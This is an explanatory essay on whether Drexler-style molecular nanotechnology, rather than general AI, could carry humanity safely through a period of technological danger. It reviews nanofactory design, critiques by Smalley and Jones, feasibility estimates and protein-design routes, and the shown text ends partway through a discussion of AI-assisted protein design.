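# Molecular nanotechnology as an alternative to general AI for a safe technological transition

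## What molecular nanotechnology is and what the proposal claims

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed form of manufacturing in which nanoscale machines place molecules precisely to build large products and more machines like themselves. A nanometre is a billionth of a metre and an atom is typically 0.1 to 0.2 nanometres wide, so the machines would be tens to hundreds of atoms across. Nobody has built such a system. Some people who worry about advanced AI have asked whether molecular nanotechnology, instead of general AI, could bring humanity safely through the arrival of technologies powerful enough to destroy it.

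Few writers have defended the whole proposal. Most of the literature bears on one part of it, and some authors support one part and reject another.

### The technology and its name

The central piece of equipment is the nanofactory. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) sets out a description by Eric Drexler, the American engineer who developed the idea. A nanofactory is a programmable machine, desktop-sized or larger, that takes in simple molecules of common elements such as carbon, oxygen, nitrogen and silicon. Inside, arrays of nanoscale devices with their own motors and gearboxes bind these molecules and guide them together at chosen places in a chosen order. A data file determines what the machine makes, as with a 3D printer. This way of making chemical bonds, by mechanically steering reactive molecules into position, is called mechanosynthesis. It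 gives much more control than chemistry in solution, where molecules drift about until they happen to meet. Drexler also argued that one nanofactory could quickly make another.

The machinery Drexler has in mind constrains how reactive molecules move, and ordinary chemical reactions form the bonds. In a later essay, *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he rejects the popular picture of molecular nanotechnology as tiny fingers picking up single atoms.

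Very little of what is now called "nanotechnology" is molecular nanotechnology. The US National Nanotechnology Initiative, the federal research programme, defines the field by size, as understanding and controlling matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres. That definition covers coatings with nanoscale particles, carbon nanotubes, DNA origami (strands of DNA that fold themselves into designed shapes) and the scanning tunnelling microscope, which can image and move individual atoms on a surface. Open Philanthropy excludes the last three from its subject because none of them allows programmable manufacturing of large objects. Drexler says "nanotechnology" meant the more ambitious technology in the 1990s, until people seeking research money for nanomaterials "hijacked" the word. He is not a neutral source, but even if he is wrong about the history, government and corporate spending on "nanotechnology"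 is a poor guide to the effort going into nanofactories.

The idea goes back to a 1981 paper in which Drexler argued that learning to design proteins would open a path to machinery that positions reactive molecules with atomic precision. His popular book *Engines of Creation* (1986) described small, mobile "assemblers" that could bond atoms into almost any stable pattern. *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his MIT dissertation, is the technical treatment. It describes factory-like systems, and its performance figures include assembling a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

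The factory-based version later became known as atomically precise manufacturing, or APM. Molecular nanotechnology is the broader term and also covers the mobile assemblers. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that the evidence for APM is stronger than the evidence for the assemblers he described in 1986, and that APM does not include a "universal assembler" able to make any possible object. Critics' arguments against a machine that can build anything may therefore not apply to a factory that works with a handful of elements.

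### Three grades of atomically precise manufacturing

Even "APM" is a loose term. Some people use it for anything that assembles molecules mechanically, others for a machine that would upend the world economy. Ben Snodin, then a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, separated the possibilities into three grades. The definitions come from Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*:

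- Core APM is a system of nanoscale, atomically precise machines that mechanically assemble small molecules into useful, atomically precise products.
- Complex APM is a highly intricate version of this, with very stiff parts that work in a vacuum and perform many operations per second. The smallest machines pass their products to slightly larger assembly systems, and so on up, until the output is a metre across or more. Machines and products need only be mostly precise.
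- Consequential APM is complex APM that makes a wide range of complex, very high-performance products for $1000 per kilogram or less, at a rate of at least 1 kg of product per kilogram of machinery every three days.

Core APM already exists in nature. The ribosome, the part of a cell that joins amino acids into proteins, is an atomically precise machine with atomically precise products. Snodin points out that no natural example shows complex or consequential APM to be possible. The proposal to use nanotechnology as an alternative to AI depends on something like consequential APM.

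The price threshold of a thousand dollars per kilogram is modest, in the range of what a laptop costs by weight and far more than the price of steel. The production rate matters more, because a nanofactory can make another nanofactory. If one kilogram of machinery makes its own mass every three days, and all of its output is used to make more, there will be about a tonne after thirty days and about a thousand tonnes after sixty, provided that raw materials and energy keep up. Drexler's figures are much stricter: $1 per kilogram, and a kilogram of product per kilogram of machinery every three hours. At that rate the first tonne takes thirty hours. Snodin deliberately chose less demanding thresholds because he thinks this weaker version would already be extremely consequential and is more likely to cover what might actually appear in the next few decades.

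Snodin also defines a wider category, "advanced nanotechnology", for anything that uses nanoscale machinery and roughly matches consequential APM in what it can manufacture. It might have softer parts or rely less on mechanical positioning. He guesses that if advanced nanotechnology exists in 2040, there is about an 80% chance it will not look like complex APM. Most of his forecasts concern this wider category. The difference matters little for the proposal, which depends on what the factories can make and how fast, but a probability estimate for advanced nanotechnology will be higher than one for Drexler's particular design.

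### General AI, narrow AI and the period of danger

General AI, often called AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work at or above human level, including AI research. Narrow AI handles a limited task. The example most often cited in connection with nanotechnology is AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins. There is a wide range between the two. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) separates narrow-purpose AI from general-purpose AI and observes that new systems are beginning to match or exceed people across many cognitive domains. A general-purpose system need not be general AI, but the more of an engineer's work it can do, the harder it is to say that a project relying on it was done "without general AI".

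The term "transformative AI" refers to an AI's effects rather than its abilities. Snodin uses Open Philanthropy's definition, AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. This definition doesn't require generality, so a narrow protein-design program that led to working nanofactories would arguably qualify. "Before transformative AI" and "without general AI" are therefore separate conditions, and an estimate that assumes the first can't be applied unchanged to the second.

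The period of danger is the time during which some actor could cause a global catastrophe with new technology and nothing reliably prevents it. The idea owes much to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In strategy notes attached to a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) called it the "acute risk period" and argued that it must end before humanity can reach a good long-term future. MIRI reasoned that humanity needs a stable stretch in which to work out what it wants, and won't get one while catastrophe is close, because people who make irreversible choices under severe time pressure will probably choose badly. It expected that ending the period would take a "risk-mitigating technology". An action that ends the period, for example by preventing anyone from building unsafe AI, is now called a pivotal act.

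MIRI thought that several future technologies might serve, though it named none of them. It expected general AI to come before the others, so it judged the most likely good path to be a limited, carefully aligned AGI that automates a small set of science and engineering tasks. A follow-up post, *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, explains that MIRI was describing what it would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, not its own plan, as some readers had thought.

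The nanotechnology proposal is consistent with this reasoning, including the need for a risk-mitigating technology, but it differs from MIRI on how people would get one. In MIRI's account, an AGI does the decisive engineering, while in the proposal humans use tools short of general AI to build a nanofactory. The proposal is attractive because much of the worry about general AI is that a system able to plan and act at a high level may pursue goals its makers did not intend, whereas a nanofactory, as Drexler describes it, executes a data file.

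### Four claims

The proposal is really a bundle of four claims, and different evidence bears on each.

1. People can build it without general AI. Human engineers, using conventional software and perhaps narrow AI, can design a nanofactory, make the first one and get it to work. The claim is false if physics rules such machines out. It is also false if the machines are possible but the engineering is beyond any human team with those tools.
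2. People can build it in time. The deadline is the arrival of dangerous general AI, or of some other catastrophe in the period of danger, whichever comes first. That deadline can move. An enforced halt to general AI would push it back by years, so this claim is partly about politics and only partly about laboratories. MIRI's expectation that AGI would arrive first runs directly against it.
3. It gives enough leverage. Leverage here means how much a given lead or investment in a technology changes the long-term outcome. Cheap and fast production is not yet a pivotal act. Somebody has to specify what the factories would make, and how those products would stop the next dangerous project.
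4. It is less dangerous than the AI route. This is a comparison, so showing that nanotechnology is dangerous does not settle it. Open Philanthropy warns that APM would probably make new weapons much easier to develop and quick to produce in quantity from a very small manufacturing base. But the AI route may contain the same hazard, since Snodin thinks transformative AI could lead rapidly to advanced nanotechnology. He also thinks the reverse is plausible, with nanotechnology providing cheaper and better computers that bring transformative AI forward. A world that sets out on either route may end up facing both technologies.

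The full proposal needs all four claims to hold. If each had a 70% chance and they were independent, the chance of all four holding would be about 24%. They are not independent, though, and some become less likely as others become more likely. A crude early nanofactory would be the easiest to finish before a deadline, but would probably give its owner the least leverage. A very powerful one would make its owner better able to stop dangerous projects, but also better able to start a war. Anyone arguing for the proposal therefore has to assume the same level of technology throughout, rather than a crude version when discussing timing and a mature one when discussing power.

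Someone can accept some of the proposal's claims without supporting its policy. Snodin takes seriously both the chance that advanced nanotechnology arrives before transformative AI and the chance that it lowers the risk of human extinction. But he tentatively thinks that speeding it up is probably a bad idea, because the effects could be good or bad and faster progress may be hard to reverse.

### Three versions of the proposal

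People who connect nanotechnology with a safe transition have at least three different arrangements in mind.

In one version, humanity builds nanotechnology instead of AGI, and nanofactories provide the protection, and perhaps much of the wealth, that people might have hoped to get from AI. Aguirre's essay argues for preventing the development of AGI and superintelligence and building other things, but the choice of nanotechnology needs a separate defence. This version is also the most politically demanding, because humanity has to keep abstaining from AGI. Either governments maintain the restriction by ordinary means while engineers develop the nanotechnology, or the nanotechnology arrives early enough to help enforce it.

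Another version puts nanotechnology before general AI, so that AGI does come eventually but into a world better prepared for it. The closest thing to a worked-out argument for this concerns whole brain emulation, which means running a scanned human brain as a computer program. Eth (2017), in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, compares emulation with AI built from scratch and with AI based loosely on the brain. He argues that it would be safer for emulation to come before AGI built from scratch, and that nanotechnology, especially nanoscale probes that record from neurons, would help it come first. This supports only part of the proposal, because Eth defines human-level AI to include emulated brains, so nanotechnology here changes which general AI comes first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the reverse order in a 2002 passage quoted in *Is rushing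 friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo?* He wanted superintelligence early, partly to shorten the world's exposure to dangerous self-replicating nanomachines.

In the remaining version, narrow AI designs the nanotechnology. This version specifies how the engineering gets done, so it can be combined with either of the other two. Drexler's later essay makes the technical case. The protein route he proposed in 1981 stalled for decades because designing proteins was so difficult, and in his view AlphaFold and newer design programs have now removed that obstacle. Turchin makes a strategic case in *Narrow AI Nanny*. He assumes that nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, and proposes that a major power use narrow AI to gain a decisive advantage and then police the world against anyone who tries to build superintelligence. New weapons from molecular manufacturing are one of the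 many possible sources of that advantage he lists, along with cyberweapons, drone swarms and better nuclear planning. Most of his plan relies on surveillance and would change little if nanofactories proved impossible.

Drexler does not present his own case as a way around AI. He summarizes his view as "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary." He writes that the path from protein engineering to mature nanofactories remains long, that design will again be the bottleneck, and that AI will set the pace. He thinks more ordinary advances in robotics, production capacity and automated research would have broadly similar implications.

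## How a nanofactory would work and whether it can be built

The first of the proposal's four claims depends on whether physics allows a nanofactory. Drexler described his machine in enough detail for others to check parts of it, and most objections concern particular steps in the design.

### From loose molecules to a finished product

Drexler's *Nanosystems* works up from the physics of small objects to gears, motors and arms, and then to an example factory. According to the summary in Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), the factory would weigh about 1 kg, take in a solution of small organic molecules, and produce a 1 kg object about 20 cm across in roughly an hour.

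The incoming molecules tumble at random, and some are the wrong kind. Drexler's solution is the sorting rotor, a wheel with pockets around its rim that fit and hold one kind of molecule. As the wheel turns, it carries these molecules through the factory wall and releases them onto a conveyor that holds each one in a known place and orientation. Several rotors in a row would purify the supply further. If each let through one wrong molecule in a hundred, and their errors were independent, six in a row would let through one in a trillion.

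The space inside the wall is a vacuum, with no solvent or stray molecules. Molecules there still vibrate with heat but no longer drift randomly. Scott, Jones and Moriarty (2005), in *Nanotechnology*, record a debate in Nottingham at which David Forrest, president of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, called moving molecules into this controlled environment the essential concept of the design.

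The machinery then bonds each molecule to a tool, a larger piece of molecular structure that serves as a handle. The tool deposits a few atoms on the workpiece and returns to be reloaded. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reproduces one of Drexler's reactions for adding carbon. The tool ends in a reactive carbon atom, attached by a double bond. It pushes this atom into a strained bond on the workpiece, along a path with no energy barrier. It then twists 90 degrees, which breaks one half of the double bond, and pulls away to break the other half, leaving the carbon atom on the workpiece. For such steps to work, the tool has to arrive within about 0.1 nanometres of its target, which is less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in diamond.

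Two kinds of machine, mills and manipulators, handle the tools and parts. Mills are production lines of belts and rollers on which each station repeats a single operation. They make standard blocks between 100 and 1,000 nanometres wide. Manipulators are stubby, computer-controlled arms that can change tools and place parts anywhere within reach. They join the blocks together and make the unusual parts that don't justify a dedicated mill.

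The blocks then pass through a series of larger and larger assembly machines, a process called convergent assembly. Drexler gives the example of a car made from a thousand pieces, each made from a thousand smaller pieces, and so on. Each stage makes the object about ten times wider, so ten stages are enough to go from the width of an atom to a metre. The larger machines cycle more slowly, but they carry far more material with each movement.

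### Why small machines would be productive

Smaller machines can work faster because their parts have less distance to travel. At one metre per second, a robot arm takes half a second to swing half a metre, but only 50 billionths of a second to swing 50 nanometres. In the letters that Baum published, Drexler argues that shrinking moving parts by a factor of a million multiplies their operating frequency by a million, and with it the output per kilogram of machinery. His factory would run more slowly than this scaling allows. At a million operations per second, the small arm would need to move at only about 5 centimetres per second.

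Each operation adds very little material, though. In *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology calculates that a single device placing a million atoms per second would take more than a billion years to make one gram, so high output requires enormous numbers of devices working at once. Snodin points out that a cubic centimetre has room for a trillion machines, each in its own cube one micrometre wide. If each added a million carbon atoms per second, they would make a cubic centimetre of diamond in about two days. Drexler's arms are smaller, and Freitas and Merkle estimate that thousands would fit in one of those cubes. This is how Drexler can reduce the time to about an hour even though most of the factory consists of conveyors, larger assembly machines and other equipment.

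*Nanosystems* opens with a list of performance figures, which Open Philanthropy reproduces. The ones that matter most for manufacturing are:

- positioning of reactive molecules to about 0.1 nanometres
- more than 10^6 mechanosynthetic operations per second per device
- assembly of a 1 kg object in under 10^4 seconds, or about 2.8 hours
- production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10^4 seconds
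- large components with tensile strengths above 5 × 10^10 pascals, some twenty times that of strong steel wire.

The list also includes very small and efficient computers.

A million operations per second has a rough precedent in biology, since Freitas and Merkle note that a fast enzyme can process almost a million molecules per second. But that enzyme makes one simple change to small molecules that drift in and out. A bacterial ribosome, which works more like a nanofactory, adds only about twenty amino acids per second.

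*A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) examines each item on the list. Rintamaki is an enthusiast who wants to do the experiments himself. He finds the mathematics works well enough to be interesting, but he expects real machines to be slower and weaker than the book suggests. He considers a million operations per second reasonable. He withholds judgement on the one-kilogram figure because nobody is close to demonstrating convergent assembly and because Drexler may have missed some of the ways in which moving parts lose energy. He also questions the book's recurring assumption that a single fault makes a component fail quickly and visibly. Slow, hidden damage would be harder for a factory to detect and work around.

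### Thirty doublings, and the power they need

If the owner of a single 1 kg nanofactory uses all its output to make more nanofactories, thirty doublings multiply the mass by slightly more than a billion, to about a million tonnes. This takes about three and a half days at 10^4 seconds per doubling, or 90 days at Snodin's threshold of three days per doubling.

The world's steelworks produce a million tonnes in about five hours, so that is not a large amount by industrial standards. But the owner started with one kilogram, and the whole million tonnes would be machinery that could double again or switch to making something else.

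Power would limit this growth before the thirtieth doubling. Half of the final mass, 5 × 10^8 kg, appears in the last doubling. If each kilogram takes 10 megajoules to make, that doubling needs 5 × 10^15 joules. Supplying this energy over 10^4 seconds would take 500 gigawatts, roughly the average electricity consumption of the United States. Supplying it over three days would take 19 gigawatts, the output of about nineteen large nuclear reactors. The 10-megajoule figure is a guess, but it is of the same order as Drexler's own. Rintamaki reports that Drexler's example factory gives off 1.1 kilowatts of heat while making a kilogram in about an hour, which comes to 4 megajoules. Making and transporting the feedstock would take extra energy.

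With only one gigawatt of power, the factories can make at most 100 kg per second, however fast their machinery could run. The fast version reaches this limit after about two days, when its mass is a thousand tonnes, and then grows at a constant rate instead of doubling. The slow version reaches it on about day 74, at 26,000 tonnes.

| | Drexler's rate | Snodin's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time | 10^4 seconds | 3 days |
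| 1 kg to a million tonnes, unlimited power | 3.5 days | 90 days |
| Power needed in the last doubling | 500 GW | 19 GW |
| 1 kg to a million tonnes, with 1 GW | about 120 days | about 190 days |

When power is limited, a 26-fold difference in doubling time shrinks to less than a factor of two. The factories might make their own solar panels, but 500 gigawatts of panels at 20% efficiency would need 2,500 square kilometres of land even in full sun. At large scale, the energy needed per kilogram and the supply of power therefore matter more than whether Drexler is right about speed. Speed matters most in the early stages, when an ordinary power station could run all the factories.

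### Whether pushing molecules together can control a reaction

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University and a Nobel laureate. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, Smalley argued that an assembler would need several tiny fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction site. Because the fingers would be made of atoms, he argued, they would be too fat to fit into the space and too sticky to let go of what they held.

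In the 2003 exchange that Baum published, Drexler replied that his designs have no such fingers and don't need them. The atoms in a reacting molecule are already bonded to their neighbours, so a machine that holds one end of the molecule also holds the rest. Enzymes and ribosomes carry out precise chemistry without a separate finger for each atom. This is a good answer to the argument as Smalley had put it, and Smalley turned to a different objection.

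Richard Smalley argued that if assemblers work like enzymes, they need water, and so they can't make anything that is unstable in water. He noted that biology has never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. Drexler answered that his factories contain no enzymes. Conveyors and arms bring the reactants together, and chemical groups built in next to the reaction site do some of the work that a solvent would do. This prevents most side reactions, because the wrong molecules never meet. Molecular vibration also brings two well-aligned reactants into contact more than a trillion times per second, so at a million synthetic steps per second, each step would allow about a million attempts.

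Smalley's claim that controlled bonding requires water was the weakest part of his case. Chemists already grow diamond from hot gas. At the Nottingham debate that Scott and colleagues record, Forrest described a 1999 experiment by Ho and Lee at Cornell University, who picked up a single carbon monoxide molecule with the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope, carried it to an iron atom on a silver surface, and bonded the two. They did this at 13 degrees above absolute zero, with no liquid present. The experiment shows that controlled bonding doesn't require water, though it does not establish mechanosynthesis in Drexler's full sense, because electric current triggered the pickup and the release. In a 2004 letter quoted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler said that no scientist he had heard of who accepted Smalley's conclusions would endorse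 this part of the argument.

Smalley made a better objection in his last letter. Many atoms move at once during a reaction, and their combined motion has to follow a particular path, but a robot arm controls only a few of these movements. He wrote that two molecules pushed together will react, but usually not in the way you want, and that the list of reactions that work reliably this way may be very short. Drexler answered that if one set of conditions gives the wrong product, the designer should choose other conditions or another product.

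Both points seem right. Engineers can choose to use only the reactions that work, but a self-copying factory needs enough of them to make all its own parts, including the tools and the equipment that reloads the tools. One missing reaction could stop it from copying itself. Only calculation and experiment can settle how many usable reactions there are. Rintamaki cites a 2008 theoretical study that proposes a minimal set of tools for building diamond, and says that no published experiment has directly followed it up. Smalley therefore did not show that nanofactories are impossible, but Drexler has not shown that there are enough usable reactions.

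### What ribosomes prove

Ribosomes, the natural example of core APM, settle part of the question by showing that physics allows nanoscale machinery to copy itself. They follow instructions from a strand of RNA, and they make the proteins that go into new ribosomes. Physics also allows such machinery to make its own mass in hours or less. Snodin notes that some bacteria double their mass in about ten minutes, much faster than the 10^4 seconds in *Nanosystems*.

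Ribosomes do not prove that a nanofactory would work. A ribosome makes a chain, which then folds up by itself in water. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter of a review that the US Congress requested, contrasts this with the proposed machines, which would join a wide range of molecular blocks in two or three dimensions. Ribosomes also insert a wrong amino acid roughly once in several thousand, whereas Drexler expects the proposed machines to have an error rate of about one in a trillion. Cells tolerate their much higher error rate because they constantly break down and replace their parts.

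Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, thinks that biology suggests a different approach from Drexler's. In the debate that Scott and colleagues record, he accepted that cells prove that some radical form of nanotechnology is possible. But biological machines do not work like small versions of ordinary ones. A pump or a gearbox obeys Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration, whereas inertia hardly matters for a protein in water. The main forces on the protein are drag, which is proportional to its speed, and a random force from the water molecules that constantly hit it. Biological machines are floppy and use these collisions to move. When a muscle protein changes shape, for example, the surrounding water molecules push it into its new position. ATP synthase, the rotating enzyme that makes the cell's chemical fuel, converts energy with more than 95%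 efficiency. Drexler's design would suppress random motion with very stiff parts, which no living thing does.

John Storrs Hall, chief scientist at the nanotechnology software company Nanorex, drew the opposite conclusion at the same debate. He pointed out that dogs don't have wheels and fish don't have propellers, but bacteria have propellers, and ATP synthase has a rotating shaft and an electric motor. Evolution produced such mechanisms only at the nanoscale, which suggested to him that physics at that scale favours mechanical engineering. His examples show that rotating machinery can work there, but they are all soft and immersed in water, so they provide little evidence about stiff parts in a vacuum. Jones acknowledged that his own argument has the same limitation, because it concerned machines in water at room temperature and a vacuum imposes different constraints. Drexler's design has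 no close relative in nature, so we can't tell from biology whether it would work.

### Thermal motion, surfaces and friction

In the Physics World article *The future of nanotechnology* (2004), Jones wrote that Drexler's approach was the least likely route to deliver results, though he did not think it contradicted any physical law. In *Six challenges for molecular nanotechnology* (2006), he turned his doubts into research questions. Five concern whether the machines would work, and the sixth is how to get from present technology to the first such machine.

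The easiest to put in numbers is thermal motion. At room temperature every part jitters, and a tool that is off target at the wrong moment may put its atom in the wrong place. In a simple classical model, the chance that sideways jitter exceeds a distance $d$ at a given moment is

$$P = \exp\left(-\frac{k_s d^2}{2 k_B T}\right)$$

where $k_s$ is the stiffness of the arm, $T$ is the absolute temperature, and $k_B$ is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. Take $d$ to be 0.154 nanometres, the distance between bonded atoms in diamond. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the chance is about 4 in 10 trillion, which is within Drexler's error rate. With 5 newtons per metre it is about 6 in 10 million, more than a million times higher. A block of diamond one micrometre wide contains about 180 billion atoms. At one error per trillion atoms, five blocks in six would be perfect.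 At 6 per 10 million, every block would have about 100,000 faults.

This sensitivity strengthens one of Jones's objections. He accepts that *Nanosystems* correctly calculates the jitter of an arm's tip to be smaller than an atom. But simulations of nanoscale machines usually fix the supports in place, and real supports would wobble too. An arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre on an equally flexible mounting has a combined stiffness of only 5. Jones wanted simulations of complex machines in which everything can move.

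Designers can reduce thermal motion by making parts thicker, because the bending stiffness of a rod rises with the fourth power of its thickness. Making the arm and its mounting 19% thicker would double the stiffness of both. A reply to *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, adds that probe microscopes have positioned their tips with atomic precision at room temperature for decades. This is strong evidence that one tip can be steady enough, but weaker evidence for a whole factory, since only the microscope's tip is nanoscale and a large, solid instrument holds it. Still, thermal motion looks like a demanding design constraint rather than a reason the machines can't work.

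Surfaces may be a worse problem. Drexler's gears and bearings are small, oddly shaped clusters of atoms with strained bonds and a lot of exposed surface. Atoms at a clean surface often rearrange into a pattern that simple models do not predict, and Jones cites work showing that the stable form of some small diamond clusters has a graphite-like coating. A gear that changed shape would be useless, but the designed shape might only need to be metastable, meaning that it could rearrange but almost never gets enough energy to do so. Quantum-chemical calculations could test this for each part.

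How much energy is available depends partly on friction. Perfect diamond surfaces should slide over each other easily, but a nanofactory contains a huge area of sliding surface in a small volume. Where Jones could compare the friction estimates in *Nanosystems* with detailed simulations, the estimates were much too low. More friction produces more heat, which makes the parts more likely to rearrange. Running the factory slowly might help a good deal. If drag rises in proportion to speed, as for an object moving slowly through a thick liquid, halving the speed halves the energy lost in each cycle. Friction is therefore a stronger objection to Drexler's production rate than to Snodin's threshold, which allows about seventy times as long per kilogram as the one-hour factory.

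Jones also doubts the motor and the factory wall. Drexler's electrostatic motor exists only in outline. Electrons would have to jump across tiny gaps, and the current depends exponentially on the width of the gap, so thermal jitter becomes a problem again. Water and oxygen would damage the machinery, so the wall's sorting system has to exclude them almost perfectly while letting feedstock in. Proponents cite the pumps in cell membranes as a precedent, but those pumps are flexible and make frequent mistakes. A cascade of rotors could in principle reach the necessary purity, but nobody had designed a rigid one in molecular detail.

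Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, who work on the diamond-based version, answered a later article by Jones in a letter that appears in Foresight Institute's *Research challenges for the diamondoid mechanosynthesis path to advanced nanotechnology*. They called several of his points "well-known research challenges, not showstoppers" and noted, for example, that sealed housings would protect a nanorobot's gears from stray biological particles. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a research group pursuing the same approach, has added Jones's problems to its own long list of unsolved ones. The two sides therefore agree on much of what needs investigating but disagree about how it will turn out. Discussing his post with readers, Jones said he would recommend rejecting a $50 million proposal to develop the technology if he had to referee one, but would award $2 million for preliminary studies of the problems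 he raised. Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use*, introducing a later interview with him, remarks on the lack of substantial effort since 2008 to resolve these questions.

### Which materials would work

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who moves atoms with probe microscopes, is closer to Drexler than his reputation as a sceptic suggests. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Philip Moriarty on September 3, 2014*, he thinks atomically precise manufacturing is probably feasible in principle for a fairly narrow range of materials, though the engineering challenges are very substantial. He rejects the idea that it could work for every material, but Drexler doesn't claim that either, so it is unclear how far they disagree.

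Moriarty and Rintamaki disagree about the best material. Moriarty finds silicon more promising than diamond-like structures because large, atomically flat areas with few defects are easier to prepare in silicon. Rintamaki objects that hardly anything except diamond-like material is stiff enough for molecular machines. Silicon is only about a sixth as stiff as diamond, but by the fourth-power rule, a silicon arm of the same length would need to be only about 60% thicker to resist bending equally well. The machines would be bulkier and probably slower, but they could still meet Snodin's threshold.

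The proposal might still work if nanofactories could use only a narrow range of materials. To copy themselves, they would need to make structural parts, motors, electrical conductors and controls. If they could make all of these from silicon and a few other elements, their number could still grow exponentially. But if any essential part had to come from a conventional factory, growth would depend on how fast that factory could supply it.

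### The official reviews

The two official reviews from this period reached different conclusions, on thin evidence. In 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, Britain's national academies of science and engineering, reported that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. Their report dealt mainly with other kinds of nanotechnology, and Open Philanthropy found only two pages in it on this subject. Those pages cite the Drexler–Smalley letters, one paper that Drexler co-wrote, and the opinion of a single Harvard chemist. They also seem to address the older "assembler" idea instead of the nanofactory, so the criticism may not apply to nanofactories.

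The US review, by a National Research Council committee, examined Drexler's factory-style proposals in more depth and included a workshop with experts in 2005. The committee identified no specific flaw in his calculations and accepted that they draw on established science. But it wrote that the machines would need a very low error rate, very high speed and near-perfect thermodynamic efficiency to make large objects. It concluded that the levels of each that such systems could eventually reach "cannot be reliably predicted at this time". It added that most researchers in the field thought it too early to try.

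The committee's main reason was a lack of experiments. A model can show that a structure would be stable once it exists, but not how to make it, and many of Drexler's structures require tools that do not yet exist. The committee compared his work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 analysis of space travel by rocket, which turned out to be right, but it put studies of space elevators in the same category. It recommended funding researchers who could produce experimental demonstrations linked to the theory.

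This review is better read as a statement that the calculations are not enough to go on than as an endorsement or a rejection, though people sometimes cite it as one or the other. The absence of a known flaw in Drexler's work is some evidence for it, but weaker evidence than if many qualified people had looked for one. Moriarty told GiveWell that few nanoscientists know the work well and that nobody had formally published a comprehensive critique of it.

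### Snodin's odds

Snodin, who has a relevant PhD, is one of the few people to have estimated how likely the technology is to be feasible. He guesses there is about a 50% chance that a sufficiently advanced civilization could build complex APM, the intricate system of stiff machines working in a vacuum, ignoring whether it would be economically viable. He knows of no convincing argument that it is impossible, but would not be very surprised if it were. One possible obstacle is that atoms come in a limited number of kinds and sizes, and there may be no arrangement of them that does everything the machines need.

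If complex APM is feasible, he guesses a 10–50% chance that consequential APM, which also has to be cheap and fast, is feasible too. That gives 5–25% overall. Consequential APM might fail because the machines are too unreliable or too expensive to maintain, or because no design exploits the theoretical advantages of small size. He guesses 20–70% for advanced nanotechnology, the broader class that includes softer machines and other methods with similar output.

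Snodin describes these numbers as very unstable and the product of relatively shallow thinking. They don't come from a model or survey. The ranges are also not independent, since the one for the broader class is roughly three times the one for consequential APM, a ratio that he says feels reasonable. The numbers are most useful for showing where a well-informed and sympathetic person has doubts. Snodin is more worried about whether a working system could be cheap and reliable than about whether mechanosynthesis is possible.

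The estimates cover what any sufficiently advanced civilization could build, so they are an upper bound on the probability of the proposal's first claim. Someone who accepts 70% for the broader class still has to multiply it by the chance that human engineers, without general AI, could find a working design and build the first nanofactory.

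## How far development can go without general AI

Engineers have proposed two routes to a first nanofactory. The soft path starts with proteins and DNA, which chemists can already make in enormous numbers. A microgram of a mid-sized protein contains about 20 trillion identical copies, but they are floppy and drift about in water, so this path works towards stiffer machines. The hard path starts with scanning probe microscopes, which can already position single atoms with a very steady tip. Each microscope has only one tip, so this path works towards positioning atoms in many places at once.

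### The soft path

The soft path has four stages. Engineers first design protein or DNA molecules that fold into chosen shapes. They then combine several of these into a positioning device that works in water. The device is a frame with a moving part that holds a reactive molecule next to a growing product, as a ribosome does, but under outside control. In the third stage, the device makes parts from materials stiffer than protein, such as heavily cross-linked polymers or small mineral crystals. Finally, machines made of these materials operate without water, and from then on the design can resemble the factory in Drexler's *Nanosystems*.

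The first stage is now routine. Researchers can fold DNA strands into designed spheres, cubes and flasks, and one team has used a DNA device against tumours in mice. *MNT Weekly Delta* (2026), an automated digest of the field, lists design rules from the University of Texas at Austin that help DNA origami fold faster and with higher yield, and a computational framework for DNA structures about a micrometre across.

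Only parts of the second stage have been built. A British team built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule at one site and sets it down at another when the acidity of the solution changes. This arm moves only between two fixed positions, but a device that builds things would have to reach many positions in a programmed order and make a bond at each.

Nobody has demonstrated the third or fourth stage, and the third may be the hardest to reach. A protein arm jitters much more than a microscope tip, so it may not be precise enough to make the stiff materials that would reduce the jitter. It might still make them if it used blocks that fit together in only one way, since the blocks would then correct small positioning errors.

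### Designing proteins with narrow and general-purpose AI

Progress in the first stage has been fast, largely because of AI. Most of that AI has been narrow, such as AlphaFold and RFdiffusion, a later program that proposes new protein shapes. But in November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* described general-purpose language models that design new proteins using only reasoning and ordinary code.

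Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026) gives the laboratory results. In the first experiment, GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each marked where a small new protein should attach. It wrote code that generated shapes for the new proteins. A specialized model, SolubleMPNN, proposed amino acid sequences for those shapes, and other specialized models helped choose which candidates to make. OpenAI's laboratory partner, Onava, tested 322 candidates, and 35 of them (10.9%) bound to their targets. Of those 35, 18 bound to the same target and only one bound to the hardest target.

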